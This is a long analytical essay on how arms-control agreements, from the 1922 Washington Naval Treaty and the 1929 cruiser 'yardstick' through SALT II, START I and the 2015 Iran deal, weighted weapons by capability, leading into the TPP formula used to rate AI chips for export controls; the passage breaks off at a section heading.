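President Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty kept the total of 2,400 to begin with, lowered it to 2,250 from 1981, and placed three sublimits inside it, as the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* shows. Let a be the number of launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, b the number for MIRVed submarine missiles, c the number of bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and d everything else. Leaving aside ballistic missiles fired from aircraft, the limits from 1981 were

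a + b + c + d ≤ 2,250

a + b + c ≤ 1,320

a + b ≤ 1,200

a ≤ 820

The tightest limit applied to MIRVed ICBMs, which counted towards all four totals. They were the most useful weapons for a first strike and, because they sat in fixed silos, the most attractive targets for one. A side that used its full 2,250 had to include at least 930 launchers or bombers with neither MIRVs nor long-range cruise missiles.

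The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each missile, so neither side could keep adding warheads to its permitted launchers. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more warheads than its owner had already tested on it. The figures below come from the treaty's agreed statements, reposted by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Missile | Side | Most warheads in tests | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
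| Minuteman III (land) | United States | 7 | 3 |
| SS-17 (land) | Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| SS-19 (land) | Soviet Union | 6 | 6 |
| SS-18 (land) | Soviet Union | 10 | 10 |
| One new light ICBM for each side | both | none yet | 10 |
| Poseidon C-3 (submarine) | United States | 14 | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (submarine) | United States | 7 | 14 |
| SS-N-18 (submarine) | Soviet Union | 7 | 14 |

The cap for Minuteman III was lower than its tested number because the United States had never deployed it with more than three warheads and promised not to. Bombers also had a cap, an average of 28 long-range cruise missiles each.

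Together, the sublimits and the caps implied a maximum number of warheads. Each side could have 820 MIRVed ICBMs with at most ten warheads each, or 8,200 warheads. Even adding one warhead for each of the remaining Soviet ICBMs, the permitted total would have been far below the 14,000 that some analysts had projected.

This is still quite different from a weighted total. If the treaty had set a ceiling of 8,200 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs, a side could have chosen 820 missiles with ten warheads each or 2,733 with three. Under SALT II it could have 820 of either, and it got nothing in return for choosing the smaller missile. So each side had a reason to put as many warheads as possible on every missile it was allowed, much as a limit on chip packages would encourage larger packages. The United States planned to use its allowance of one new ICBM type for the MX, which carried ten warheads.

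The negotiators needed a way to verify the caps without looking inside deployed missiles. They relied on flight tests, because each side could watch the other's tests and record their radio signals. Once a type of missile had flown with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried a single warhead. The same rule applied to launchers. Because ambiguous cases were counted against the owner, some forces were overcounted. According to the Aerospace Corporation's history of the treaty, the parties also agreed not to encrypt test signals where doing so would impede verification.

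Other clauses blocked ways around the caps. In a test, a missile could not make more aiming and releasing manoeuvres than its permitted number of warheads, whether or not it released anything. A side therefore could not rehearse releasing 14 warheads from a missile allowed to carry ten. It also could not test or deploy an existing type of MIRVed ICBM with lighter warheads than it had tested on that type. Lighter warheads would have made it easier to fit extra ones later.

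SALT II was also more exact about missile size. It defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM then deployed, the Soviet SS-19. It replaced the loose 1972 rule on silo dimensions with a 32 per cent limit on any increase in volume, which is the increase from making a silo 15 per cent wider. The 1972 wording had not clearly ruled out making it 15 per cent deeper as well, which would increase its volume by 52 per cent.

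SALT II never took legal effect. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. Both governments said they would observe its limits anyway, but President Reagan abandoned them in 1986, citing Soviet violations.

Equal ceilings did not satisfy the original critics. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a supporter praises the treaty for ending the Soviet numerical advantage, and an opponent replies that it still fails the standard of the Jackson amendment. The treaty barred both sides from adding launchers for heavy ICBMs, so the Soviet Union could keep its SS-18s, while the United States had no modern equivalent and could not build one. It limited the throw-weight of each missile but not the total, so the Soviet payload advantage that Jackson had complained of in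 1972 could continue under equal launcher ceilings.

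## Weighting by one physical measure

The critics of SALT who complained about Soviet throw-weight were in effect asking for a different counting rule, in which each missile would count in proportion to the weight it could carry. This is the simplest kind of capability weighting. It makes the weight of each type a single physical quantity, such as its mass in tons. Negotiators have to agree on which quantity to use and how to measure it, but the measurements then determine how many old items equal one new one.

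### Battleships by the ton

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. The treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These limits governed the ships each navy would build to replace old ones as they reached the age of 20. Until then, each power kept a list of named ships, which would total 558,950 tons for Britain, 525,850 for the United States and 301,320 for Japan.

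A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so navies state its weight as displacement. That weight changes as the ship uses fuel and stores, so the parties had to agree on the condition in which to measure it. They chose *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with all its ammunition and provisions but no fuel or reserve boiler water. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on a naval history blog, explains that the Americans objected to counting fuel because their ships had to cross the Pacific. If fuel had counted, a ship carrying 8,000 tons of it would have had 4,000 tons less for guns, armour and engines than a rival of equal tonnage carrying 4,000 tons.

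The definition applied only to new ships. Existing ships kept the ratings their navies had given them, and those navies had used different methods. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the British revealed in 1927 that their capital ships came to about 604,000 standard tons. This differed from the treaty's list by about 45,000 tons, more than the weight of any battleship the treaty allowed a navy to build.

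The treaty had no inspectors, but each government had to report the displacement of a new capital ship along with its length, beam (width) and draught (depth below the waterline). The dimensions allow a rough check of the reported displacement. Suppose a hull is 700 feet long, 106 feet wide and 30 feet deep in the water, and fills 55 per cent of a box of that size. It displaces about 1.22 million cubic feet of sea water, which at 35 cubic feet to the ton weighs about 35,000 tons. If the true draught were 36 feet, the ship would weigh about 42,000 tons. Draught is the easiest dimension to lie about, and Naval Gazing offers a guess that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent this way before the cheating became obvious. Japan did cheat, most seriously with its Mogami-class cruisers.

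A limit on total tonnage alone would have let each navy put its allowance into a few enormous ships. A navy allowed 525,000 tons could have had 15 battleships of 35,000 tons or ten of 52,500, and larger ships can carry heavier guns and thicker armour. Rivals would then have had to build larger ships too. The treaty therefore limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to a calibre of 16 inches. Calibre matters because a shell's weight rises with roughly the cube of its width, so a 16-inch shell weighs about 50 per cent more than a 14-inch shell of the same shape. The London Treaty of 1936 (text held by the National Library of New Zealand) kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the calibre limit to 14 inches, though the lower calibre depended on which other powers joined.

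Further limits stopped navies from building battleships under another name. Most aircraft carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons, and none could have guns larger than 8 inches. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or have guns larger than 8 inches. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but with a few exceptions it could not change the side armour or the main guns. The United States also applied this allowance to two new carriers, the Lexington and the Saratoga. According to Naval Gazing, it listed them at 33,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed for a carrier, although they displaced 36,000.

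Even with these limits, equal tonnage did not convince the US Navy that its fleet was equal to Britain's. In 1925 its advisory body, the General Board, complained that American battleships were inferior to British ones in speed and gun range, which tonnage does not measure. Altering a gun's mounting so that the barrel can point higher increases its range and adds little weight. An American plan to do this started a bitter dispute with Britain over whether the treaty allowed it.

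Competition also moved to ships that had no total ceiling. Navies built cruisers up to the per-ship limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. By 1927, Braisted reports, the British Empire was building 13 such cruisers and Japan was building or planning eight. The United States had authorised eight, and by early 1929 its programme had grown to 23. Because these ships were difficult to compare with smaller cruisers, negotiators later tried a "yardstick" that combined several measures.

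### Missiles by throw-weight

START I used the same method for ballistic missiles. It limited the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 metric tons, starting seven years after the treaty took effect. According to data reposted by the Federation of American Scientists, the totals in September 1990 were 6,626.3 tons for the Soviet Union and 2,361.3 for the United States. The Soviet Union therefore had to cut its throw-weight by 46 per cent, whereas the United States could have added 52 per cent. The equal ceiling bound only one side, as the launcher freeze of 1972 had done in practice.

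Throw-weight is harder to define than the weight of a ship, because a missile can carry more over a short distance than over a long one. The US State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* defined an existing type's throw-weight as the greatest load the missile had carried in a flight test. For a new type, it also had to be at least the load the missile could in theory carry 11,000 kilometres from land or 9,500 kilometres from a submarine. Without this minimum, a country could have tested a new missile with a light load and added more later. The missile's owner calculated the minimum by its own methods, but on agreed assumptions, such as full fuel tanks and an Earth that did not rotate.

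The negotiators also had to decide which parts of the missile to weigh. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol*, an official American commentary, they anticipated that a missile could drop a dummy load moments before its engine shut down. The load would fly almost as far as a warhead, but a rule that counted only what separated after shutdown would miss it. So the protocol counted whatever separated once the final stage was within 1,000 metres per second of its speed at shutdown, or once it first released a warhead or decoy, whichever came first. The Soviet Union insisted on leaving out the shroud, the cover that protects the warheads on the way up, although a country might use a heavy shroud to test whether a missile could carry extra load.

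A clause for missiles whose final stage releases the warheads caused more trouble. The Americans believed that both sides had written it for one Soviet missile, the SS-N-23. Late in the talks, the Soviet Union declared that none of its missiles, including the SS-N-23, worked that way. The United States gave way on that missile but reserved the right to contest later ones of similar design. If the two sides disputed a missile's rating, the owner's figure would stand until a joint commission settled the dispute.

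Each side could check the ratings from flight-test data instead of weighing anything. START I tightened SALT II's rules on the radio signals from flight tests by requiring both sides to leave them unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and to exchange the recordings and the missile's acceleration profile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991). An engine of known thrust accelerates a heavy load more slowly than a light one, so each side could calculate the load's mass from the acceleration. The parties rounded the results to the nearest 50 kilograms and allowed the rating of an existing type to grow by no more than 21 per cent.

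They used two other counts alongside throw-weight. Each missile counted as one towards a ceiling of 1,600 missiles and bombers, and its attributed warheads counted towards a ceiling of 4,900. The table shows how differently four missiles rated. The American throw-weights come from data published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. The Russian figures come from *Bulava has six warheads* (2006), which reports an early rating for the Bulava that flight tests had not yet confirmed.

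| Missile | Units | Warheads | Throw-weight (tons) | Warheads per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 1 | 3 | 1.15 | 2.6 |
| Peacekeeper (US) | 1 | 10 | 3.95 | 2.5 |
| SS-N-23 (Soviet, later Russian) | 1 | 4 | 2.80 | 1.4 |
| Bulava (Russia) | 1 | 6 | 1.15 | 5.2 |

Throw-weight closely tracks the number of warheads for the two American missiles, but it is a poor guide for the Russian ones. The Bulava carries 50% more warheads than the SS-N-23 with about two-fifths of the throw-weight. If throw-weight had been the only limit, a side could have used its 3,600 tons to deploy about 5,100 warheads on SS-N-23s or 18,800 on Bulavas.

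Throw-weight is a better guide to how many warheads a side could add later, and START I also used it for that purpose. The treaty counted a new type of missile as carrying at least as many warheads as would fit into 40 per cent of its throw-weight, using the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it. A missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a 200-kilogram warhead would count as carrying at least eight, even if its owner had never tested it with more than four.

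None of the ceilings covered accuracy. The distance at which a nuclear explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its power, so halving a warhead's miss distance has the same effect on a hardened silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful. A country could therefore cut its throw-weight by half and still threaten more silos than before if it improved its guidance enough. The treaty banned any increase in the throw-weight of the largest Soviet missiles, but it let the Soviet Union keep modernising them.

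### Why the Iran deal counted centrifuges

The Washington Naval Treaty and START I both used measures that outsiders could check reasonably well, and left engineers free to improve whatever the measure omitted. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers removed most of that freedom by fixing the type of centrifuge, and then simply counted centrifuges.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas to separate uranium-235, the isotope useful for reactors and bombs, from the heavier and more common uranium-238. Engineers measure how much separation a centrifuge can do in *separative work units* (SWU) per year, which would be the natural weight for a treaty. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) rates Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, at about 0.8 SWU a year, the IR-2m at 4 to 5, and the IR-6 at 6 to 10. It rates the IR-9, of which Iran had installed a single machine, at 34 to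 50.

The deal nevertheless limited Iran's capacity at its main plant at Natanz by counting machines. The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* gives the limit as a "total installed uranium enrichment capacity of 5060 IR-1 centrifuges". Counting works here because every permitted machine was of the same type. If each of n machines has the same weight w, the weighted total is w × n, so a limit on n also limits the total. At 0.8 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s can do about 4,050 SWU. If Iran had been free to choose the type, the same number of IR-6s could have done between 30,000 and 50,000.

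Fixing the type of centrifuge took many more clauses than setting the number. EEAS's *Annex I*, the detailed terms published by the European Union's diplomatic service, required Iran to store its surplus centrifuges, including its IR-2ms, under monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a broken one, and the IAEA had to confirm the breakage. The terms also limited Iran to 30 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, and required them to stay in their existing arrangement.

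Iran could still test better centrifuges, but only in small numbers. For ten years it could run no more than ten IR-4s together, and it could test up to 30 IR-6s or IR-8s only after eight and a half years. Iran was not allowed to accumulate enriched uranium from the tests, so for the IR-6 and IR-8 it had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together through welded pipes. A joint commission had to approve any new design before Iran could build a prototype.

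This spared the negotiators an argument over ratings. Iran Watch calculates the IR-1's capacity from output reported by the IAEA, but it bases its figure for the IR-2m on a Pakistani centrifuge of similar design. Its upper figures for the IR-6 and later models come from Iranian claims, which may use a unit of separative work that gives numbers 1.47 times as high. A weighted ceiling would have required both sides to agree on each of these figures. Avoiding this required a ten-year restriction on research that applied only to Iran. Two rivals limiting each other this way would both have to stop improving their equipment, or at least stop deploying the improvements.

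Once the type of centrifuge was no longer fixed, the number of machines stopped tracking capacity. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its limits. By February 2025 Iran was enriching uranium with almost 16,900 centrifuges that could do about 43,800 SWU a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). That was 3.3 times as many machines as the deal had allowed at Natanz, but nearly 11 times the capacity. In May Iran had fewer than half as many IR-6s installed as IR-1s, but the IR-6s had more than three times the capacity, even at their lowest rating. In June Israeli and American attacks destroyed or disabled all of the almost 22,000 installed centrifuges, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) reported in September.

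Freezing the centrifuge type also depends on knowing what the factories make. The IAEA (2025) reported that, after more than four years without the necessary monitoring, it had permanently lost track of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and their main parts. Measuring separative work would not have fully captured this danger either, because better machines are easier to hide. A secret plant would need only about 400 to 700 IR-6s to match the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s.

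## Weighting by a formula of several measures

Tonnage and throw-weight each leave out things that matter in a fight, so some negotiators have tried to combine several measures in one formula. The fullest attempt in a treaty negotiation was the "yardstick" for cruisers, which the United States and Britain discussed in 1929 and 1930.

### From a naval unit to a yardstick

The US Navy first faced the question in the summer of 1921, before the Washington conference, when Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, asked the General Board what constituted a "naval unit" and what a fair ratio between the five main navies would be. Two weeks later, according to Braisted, the secretary of state asked for a "yardstick" to govern the limits. Instead of producing a formula, the Board treated capital ships as the ultimate measure of naval power and proposed ceilings of a million tons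 each for Britain and the United States and 600,000 for Japan. The American delegation roughly halved those figures but kept tonnage as the unit.

Cruisers, which had no ceiling on total tonnage, were harder to limit. The United States had few bases in the Pacific and wanted 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns and a long range. Britain had bases around the world and long trade routes to patrol, so it wanted many smaller ships. At Geneva in 1927, the British proposed to limit the number of 10,000-ton cruisers and to confine almost all others to 6-inch guns and 7,500 tons, later reduced to 6,000 (Hansard 1927). The Americans wanted to build as many of the largest ships as they liked within an agreed total. They would accept no more than 400,000 tons, but the 70 to 75 cruisers Britain claimed came to about 600,000, and the conference failed.

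A formula could solve this problem. If a small cruiser counted for less than a large one, Britain could have more ships and more tons and the two navies could still be considered equal. Hilary Jones, a retired admiral and the US Navy's leading authority on naval limitation, suggested something like this at the State Department in February 1929. In April Hugh Gibson, the American ambassador to Belgium, proposed it publicly at a League of Nations disarmament commission. The British delegate, who had been told in advance, endorsed it. Jones privately called Gibson's speech "a mess" because it contained a method but no numbers (Fanning 1994, *Peace and Disarmament*).

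### The American formulas

President Hoover asked Jones for the numbers in June. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, gives his formula as

E = D × A × G

where E is a ship's battle efficiency, D its displacement in tons, A a factor for age and G a factor for the calibre of its guns. A new ship has an A of 1, which falls by 0.02 a year until the ship reaches the scrapping age of 20. Jones set G at 1 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns.

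The General Board disliked the whole idea. It told the navy secretary in July that naval strength was not just the sum of the strengths of different types of ship, because each type had its own tasks. If the government insisted on a formula, the Board wanted only displacement and age in it, since further factors would bring "complexity and disagreement on evaluation". Its own version, submitted on 1 August, was E = D × A, with

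A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

where n is the ship's age in years and K is a constant. Braisted reports that the Board valued a 20-year-old cruiser at half its original worth. That implies a K of 972 for cruisers, because (18 × 27)/972 = 0.5.

Under Jones's formula, a ship therefore loses value at a steady rate, whereas under the Board's it loses little at first and much more towards the end. The table applies both formulas to a 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns.

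| Age of ship | A (Jones) | A (Board) | Rated tons (Jones) | Rated tons (Board) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.90 | 0.96 | 6,048 | 6,741 |
| 10 years | 0.80 | 0.86 | 5,376 | 6,021 |
| 15 years | 0.70 | 0.71 | 4,704 | 4,940 |
| 20 years | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4,032 | 3,500 |

A new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns rates 10,000 under either formula. It equals 1.86 of the ten-year-old ships by Jones's formula and 1.66 by the Board's. It equals 2.5 20-year-old ships by Jones's formula and 2.9 by the Board's. The results of two American formulas, written for the same government within six weeks of each other, therefore differed by more than a tenth for ordinary ships.

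The age factor also made parity temporary. Suppose one navy has 100,000 tons of new cruisers and another has 125,000 tons that are ten years old, all with 8-inch guns. Jones's formula rates both at 100,000. Ten years later the second navy replaces its ships ton for ton. Its new ships rate 125,000, while the first navy's, now ten years old, rate 80,000. A treaty using the formula would have needed another rule for replacements. Jones later told the American delegation in London that he had meant the yardstick only for particular building programmes at a particular time.

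The gun factor was the most open to dispute. Jones argued that sailors could load 6-inch guns by hand and fire them faster, so the guns delivered as much weight of shell as 8-inch guns and were as effective at normal battle ranges. Price gives the rates as nine shots a minute for the 6-inch gun and three for the 8-inch. An 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch shell of the same shape, so at these rates a 6-inch gun fired about 27 per cent more weight per minute. Captain W. W. Smyth of the Bureau of Ordnance cited navy tests in which the 8-inch gun scored better at long range. A single value for G therefore holds only for a particular distance between the ships. It also does not account for how many guns each ship has.

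### Bargaining over the discounts

Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, wanted as few factors as possible. In a telegram of 11 July to Charles Dawes, the ambassador in London, he proposed displacement, guns and age (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, 1929). He left out speed, protection and habitability because he thought them "entirely relative to the other factors", and he didn't expect "a mathematical nicety". Price objects that speed and armour are vital to a warship. But each would have needed its own scale, and the American heavy cruisers would have gained from their speed and lost from their thin armour.

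Later that month Stimson suggested taking the 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as the standard. He told Dawes in another State Department telegram that once both sides accepted this, the technical question would be how much to discount for age and gun calibre. He also proposed comparing the fleets as they would stand in 1936, because this would "better accommodate the British situation". The date mattered because Britain had many cruisers built around 1918. On Jones's age scale, a cruiser built that year would count for 78 per cent of its tonnage in a 1929 comparison but only 64 per cent in a 1936 one.

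The two governments never compared their discounts. Jones and the Board kept their values from the British, and the British position emerged mainly through letters from Ramsay MacDonald, the new Labour prime minister. According to Fanning, he thought one large cruiser was worth two and a half to four and a half small ones. In one letter he called large cruisers "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft".

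Part of the difference is only apparent. The 35 cruisers with 6-inch guns in the British proposal of early September averaged about 5,400 tons. Under Jones's formula, a new heavy cruiser equals 1.9 such ships if they are new and 3.2 if they are 20 years old, a range that overlaps MacDonald's. The rest probably reflects a real disagreement about size. Jones's formula is proportional to displacement, so two 5,000-ton ships always equal one 10,000-ton ship with the same guns and age. MacDonald evidently thought the larger ship was worth more than the two smaller ones.

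The British also believed in an "absolute need" for a certain minimum of cruisers, as Gibson explained in a letter that Dawes forwarded to Washington in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*. No rating of fighting strength could measure this need, because a 10,000-ton cruiser may rate the same as two smaller ones but can't patrol two trade routes at once. MacDonald told Gibson that he considered war with the United States out of the question and was concerned only with what Britain needed against other powers.

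Even so, the two sides came much closer. MacDonald started at 60 cruisers, 15 of them heavy, and in August came down to 50. By early September he was asking for 339,000 tons and offering the United States 18 heavy cruisers, while the General Board wanted 21.

### The White House calculation

On 11 September Hoover called the General Board to the White House and asked how many cruisers would give the United States parity with Britain's 50. Captain R. L. Ghormley, the Board's secretary, first used only displacement and age, and got 21 heavy cruisers, the ten existing 7,000-ton cruisers of the Omaha class, and five new 7,000-ton ships with 6-inch guns. Hoover told him to include the gun factor, and the number of new ships fell from five to four and a half.

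That step can be roughly reconstructed. The United States would have six more heavy cruisers than Britain, or 60,000 tons, so it had to have correspondingly less light cruiser tonnage. With no gun factor, the difference is 60,000 rated tons of light cruisers. With a factor of 0.96, it is 60,000/0.96, or 62,500. The extra 2,500 tons is about a third of a new cruiser, close to the half that Ghormley took off. A factor of 0.8 would have removed about two of the five new American cruisers, and a factor of 0.63 would have removed all five. The Board had complained that the results depended on subjective values, and it was right on this point, since a different judgement about one gun could change the American allowance by 35,000 tons, more than the gap that remained between the two governments.

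Hoover thought the matter was settled. But when the navy secretary brought the Board a telegram that afternoon describing 21 heavy cruisers, the ten Omahas and four new ships as parity, the admirals refused to agree, saying they had only confirmed the arithmetic. After eight that evening, they accepted the same list with five new ships instead of four, a total of about 315,500 tons. Under their formula, the United States could match Britain with 23,500 fewer tons because its ships would be newer.

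The two governments now disagreed about three ships. A State Department telegram described the question as whether these ships should have 8-inch guns, or whether the United States should instead build about four smaller ships with 6-inch guns. In a November speech, Dawes described the difference as 30,000 tons out of a combined 2.4 million, according to the newspaper report *Naval Parity* (Hawera Star, 1929).

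The yardstick couldn't close this gap because Japan wanted seven heavy cruisers for every ten American ones. If the United States had built the 23 the Board originally wanted, that ratio would have given Japan 16, one more than Britain. With 18 American ships, the Japanese figure fell to 13, and MacDonald hoped to persuade Japan to accept 12. He therefore had to keep the number of American heavy cruisers down, regardless of how many light cruisers each was worth under the yardstick.

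### Why the London Treaty used two classes

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 dropped the formula. It divided cruisers into heavy ones, with guns larger than 6.1 inches, and light ones, with guns of 6.1 inches or less, and gave each class its own limit. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers and 143,500 tons of light ones, Britain 15 and 192,200 tons, and Japan 12 and 100,450 tons. Within each class, every ton counted equally, regardless of the ship's age.

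This gave each government a direct limit on the ships it feared. Britain and Japan didn't have to agree on the value of an 8-inch gun to see how many heavy cruisers the United States would have. It also suited a negotiation with several parties. Fanning reports that Hoover and Stimson had begun to worry that a yardstick would draw other countries into separate technical talks and confuse the public.

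The treaty did contain one exchange rate. The United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. The table compares this rate with the others discussed. MacDonald's range is based on a small cruiser of 5,400 tons, but he may have had old ships in mind.

| Proposal | Light-cruiser tons equal to one 10,000-ton heavy cruiser |
|---|---|
| General Board, August 1929 | 10,000 |
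| Jones, 1929 | 10,400 |
| American draft in London, January 1930 | 11,700 |
| London Treaty | 15,166 |
| MacDonald, summer 1929 | 13,500 to 24,300 |

The treaty's exchange rate seems to come from the tonnage totals rather than from a judgement about guns. If the United States used the option for all three ships, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 189,000 tons of light ones. The sum, 339,000 tons, is exactly the British total. The negotiators could agree on a rate for three ships because they knew what total they wanted.

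Splitting cruisers by gun calibre had a drawback, because the treaty let a light cruiser displace as much as a heavy one. Captain Harry Yarnell, one of the American advisers, was already recommending a 10,000-ton ship with twelve 6-inch guns. Japan and the United States both later built large light cruisers with 15 guns each, and Japan eventually replaced the guns on its four Mogami-class ships with 8-inch ones.

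American admirals disagreed about whether the treaty had achieved parity. In the Senate Naval Affairs Committee's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), a summary of the hearings, four witnesses say that it gave parity with Britain and nine say that it did not. Admiral William Pratt, the delegation's chief naval adviser, called fleet combat strength "a definite measurable quantity". Rear Admiral John Chase replied that nobody could compute it exactly, and that the fair course was to give each country equal tonnage and let it build what it needed. Several others wanted the comparison to include bases and merchant ships. Counting those would have made Britain look stronger and justified a larger American fleet, but the navy secretary pointed out that it would also have invited Britain to count American assets such as fuel and food supplies.

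### Armoured division equivalents

The US Army took up the same problem on land in the 1970s, for its own analysis and not for a treaty. Its method had the ungainly name of WEI/WUV, for *weapon effectiveness indices* and *weighted unit values*. Analysts first compared each weapon with a standard one of the same kind, so that a tank a tenth better than the standard tank had an index of 1.1. They based a tank's index on its firepower, mobility and protection. They then gave each category, such as tanks, artillery or anti-tank weapons, a weight for its importance in battle, drawing heavily on the judgement of officers. The score of a force is

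S = Σ V × (Σ e × n)

where n is the number of weapons of one type, e is that type's index, and V is the weight of the category. The inner sum runs over the types in a category and the outer one over the categories. Dividing S by the score of a standard American armoured division gives the force's size in *armoured division equivalents*.

In an example with invented weights, a tank has a category weight of 60, an artillery piece 80 and an anti-tank launcher 30.

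| | Standard division | Force X | Force Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks (index) | 300 (1.0) | 400 (0.7) | 200 (1.1) |
| Artillery pieces (index) | 70 (1.0) | 100 (0.9) | 50 (1.0) |
| Anti-tank launchers (index) | 150 (1.0) | 50 (0.6) | 100 (1.0) |
| Score | 28,100 | 24,900 | 20,200 |
| Division equivalents | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Force X has twice as many tanks as Force Y, but its score is only 23 per cent higher because its tanks are worse and Y has more anti-tank weapons. Similarly, Western comparisons in the 1980s generally showed a smaller Warsaw Pact lead over NATO in division equivalents than in tanks.

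The category weights were the most obviously subjective part of the method, but they may have mattered less than the indices in a comparison of the two alliances. Whatever positive weights are used, the ratio between two weighted totals lies between the lowest and highest ratios for the separate categories. In the holdings declared for the CFE Treaty, the Warsaw Pact led by 32 per cent in tanks, 31 per cent in artillery and 25 per cent in armoured combat vehicles, so no weighting of these three could have put its overall lead outside that range. Including helicopters, in which NATO was slightly ahead, would have widened the range, as would including anti-tank missiles, which the treaty did not count. But an analyst could find equality in tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles only by claiming that NATO's weapons were better.

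Critics objected that the score left out training, supply, terrain and surprise, and that adding weapons together ignores how they depend on each other. Under the formula, a force could replace all its infantry weapons with artillery and become stronger on paper. In 1929 the General Board had made much the same complaint about summing ships. Defenders could reply that a plain count of tanks leaves out all of those things, and quality too. That reply works well for estimates of the balance of forces, since an analyst can vary the weights and see whether the conclusion changes. But a treaty has to fix one set of weights, and the side whose forces they overrate must then give up equipment.

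### How far self-interest defeats a formula

In the 1929 talks, each navy to some extent played down its own ships, as we would expect if composite weights fail because each side wants its own equipment to count for little. Rear Admiral Andrew Long of the General Board told Congress in 1928 that a 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would have no chance of victory against one with 8-inch guns. Yet Jones, who also championed the 8-inch gun, put the difference at 4 per cent when the question was how many ships the United States could have. MacDonald, whose navy relied on small cruisers, said that large ones were worth far more.

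Outsiders could do the same with other measures. *The American Fleet*, a newspaper article published before the London conference, used a "yardstick" that counted heavy guns and concluded that the United States was well ahead. Dawes had expected such trouble. In a speech quoted in *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"*, another newspaper report, he said he would expect a joint commission of naval experts to fail to agree on a formula.

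But self-interest doesn't explain everything. The Board's formula, which had no gun factor, favoured the United States even more than Jones's did, but the Board had opposed using any formula at all. Jones's warning that the 6-inch cruiser was valuable to a country with Britain's bases was reasonable. American officers also disagreed among themselves about what they were measuring, though this could gain them nothing from the British. Some meant the strength of two fleets in battle and others the ability to protect trade across an ocean, so no single formula could have satisfied both groups, even if Britain had accepted every number in it.

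The yardstick partly succeeded, because it gave the two governments a reason to reopen talks after Geneva and a way to describe unequal tonnages as parity. Britain made the largest concession, from 60 cruisers to 50, more because its Labour government wanted to save money and get on with Washington than because of any calculation. The negotiators narrowed their dispute to three ships while keeping their formulas secret from each other, which suggests that fleet sizes were easier to agree on than weights would have been.

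## How an accelerator can be rated

Negotiators limiting AI chips could start from the published formula that American export controls already use to rate chips, whereas in 1929 each navy had to invent its own formula for rating cruisers. The export-control formula uses only two inputs, a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works on, and chip makers usually advertise both.

### From operations per second to a weight

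The score is called *total processing performance*, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip could in theory perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C), and the computation in AI models consists largely of such steps. The 2 is there because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied.

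Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.5 trillion steps. Its score is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it performs about twice as many operations, 1,979 trillion, so its score is almost the same. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the rule uses the highest score.

Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for *sparse* calculations, in which the chip skips values that are zero. TPP excludes these higher speeds. If it counted them, the H100 would score 31,648 without being any faster at ordinary work.

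Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its weight in *H100-equivalents*, so a chip with a TPP of 31,648 counts as two H100s. Because TPP includes every processing unit in a chip, it avoids the argument over whether to count packages or dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C puts two older 910B chips in one package, according to the market-research firm TrendForce (2025). A count of packages would miss the second 910B, but TPP includes it. Nvidia announced its Rubin system as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

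### Current chips on one scale

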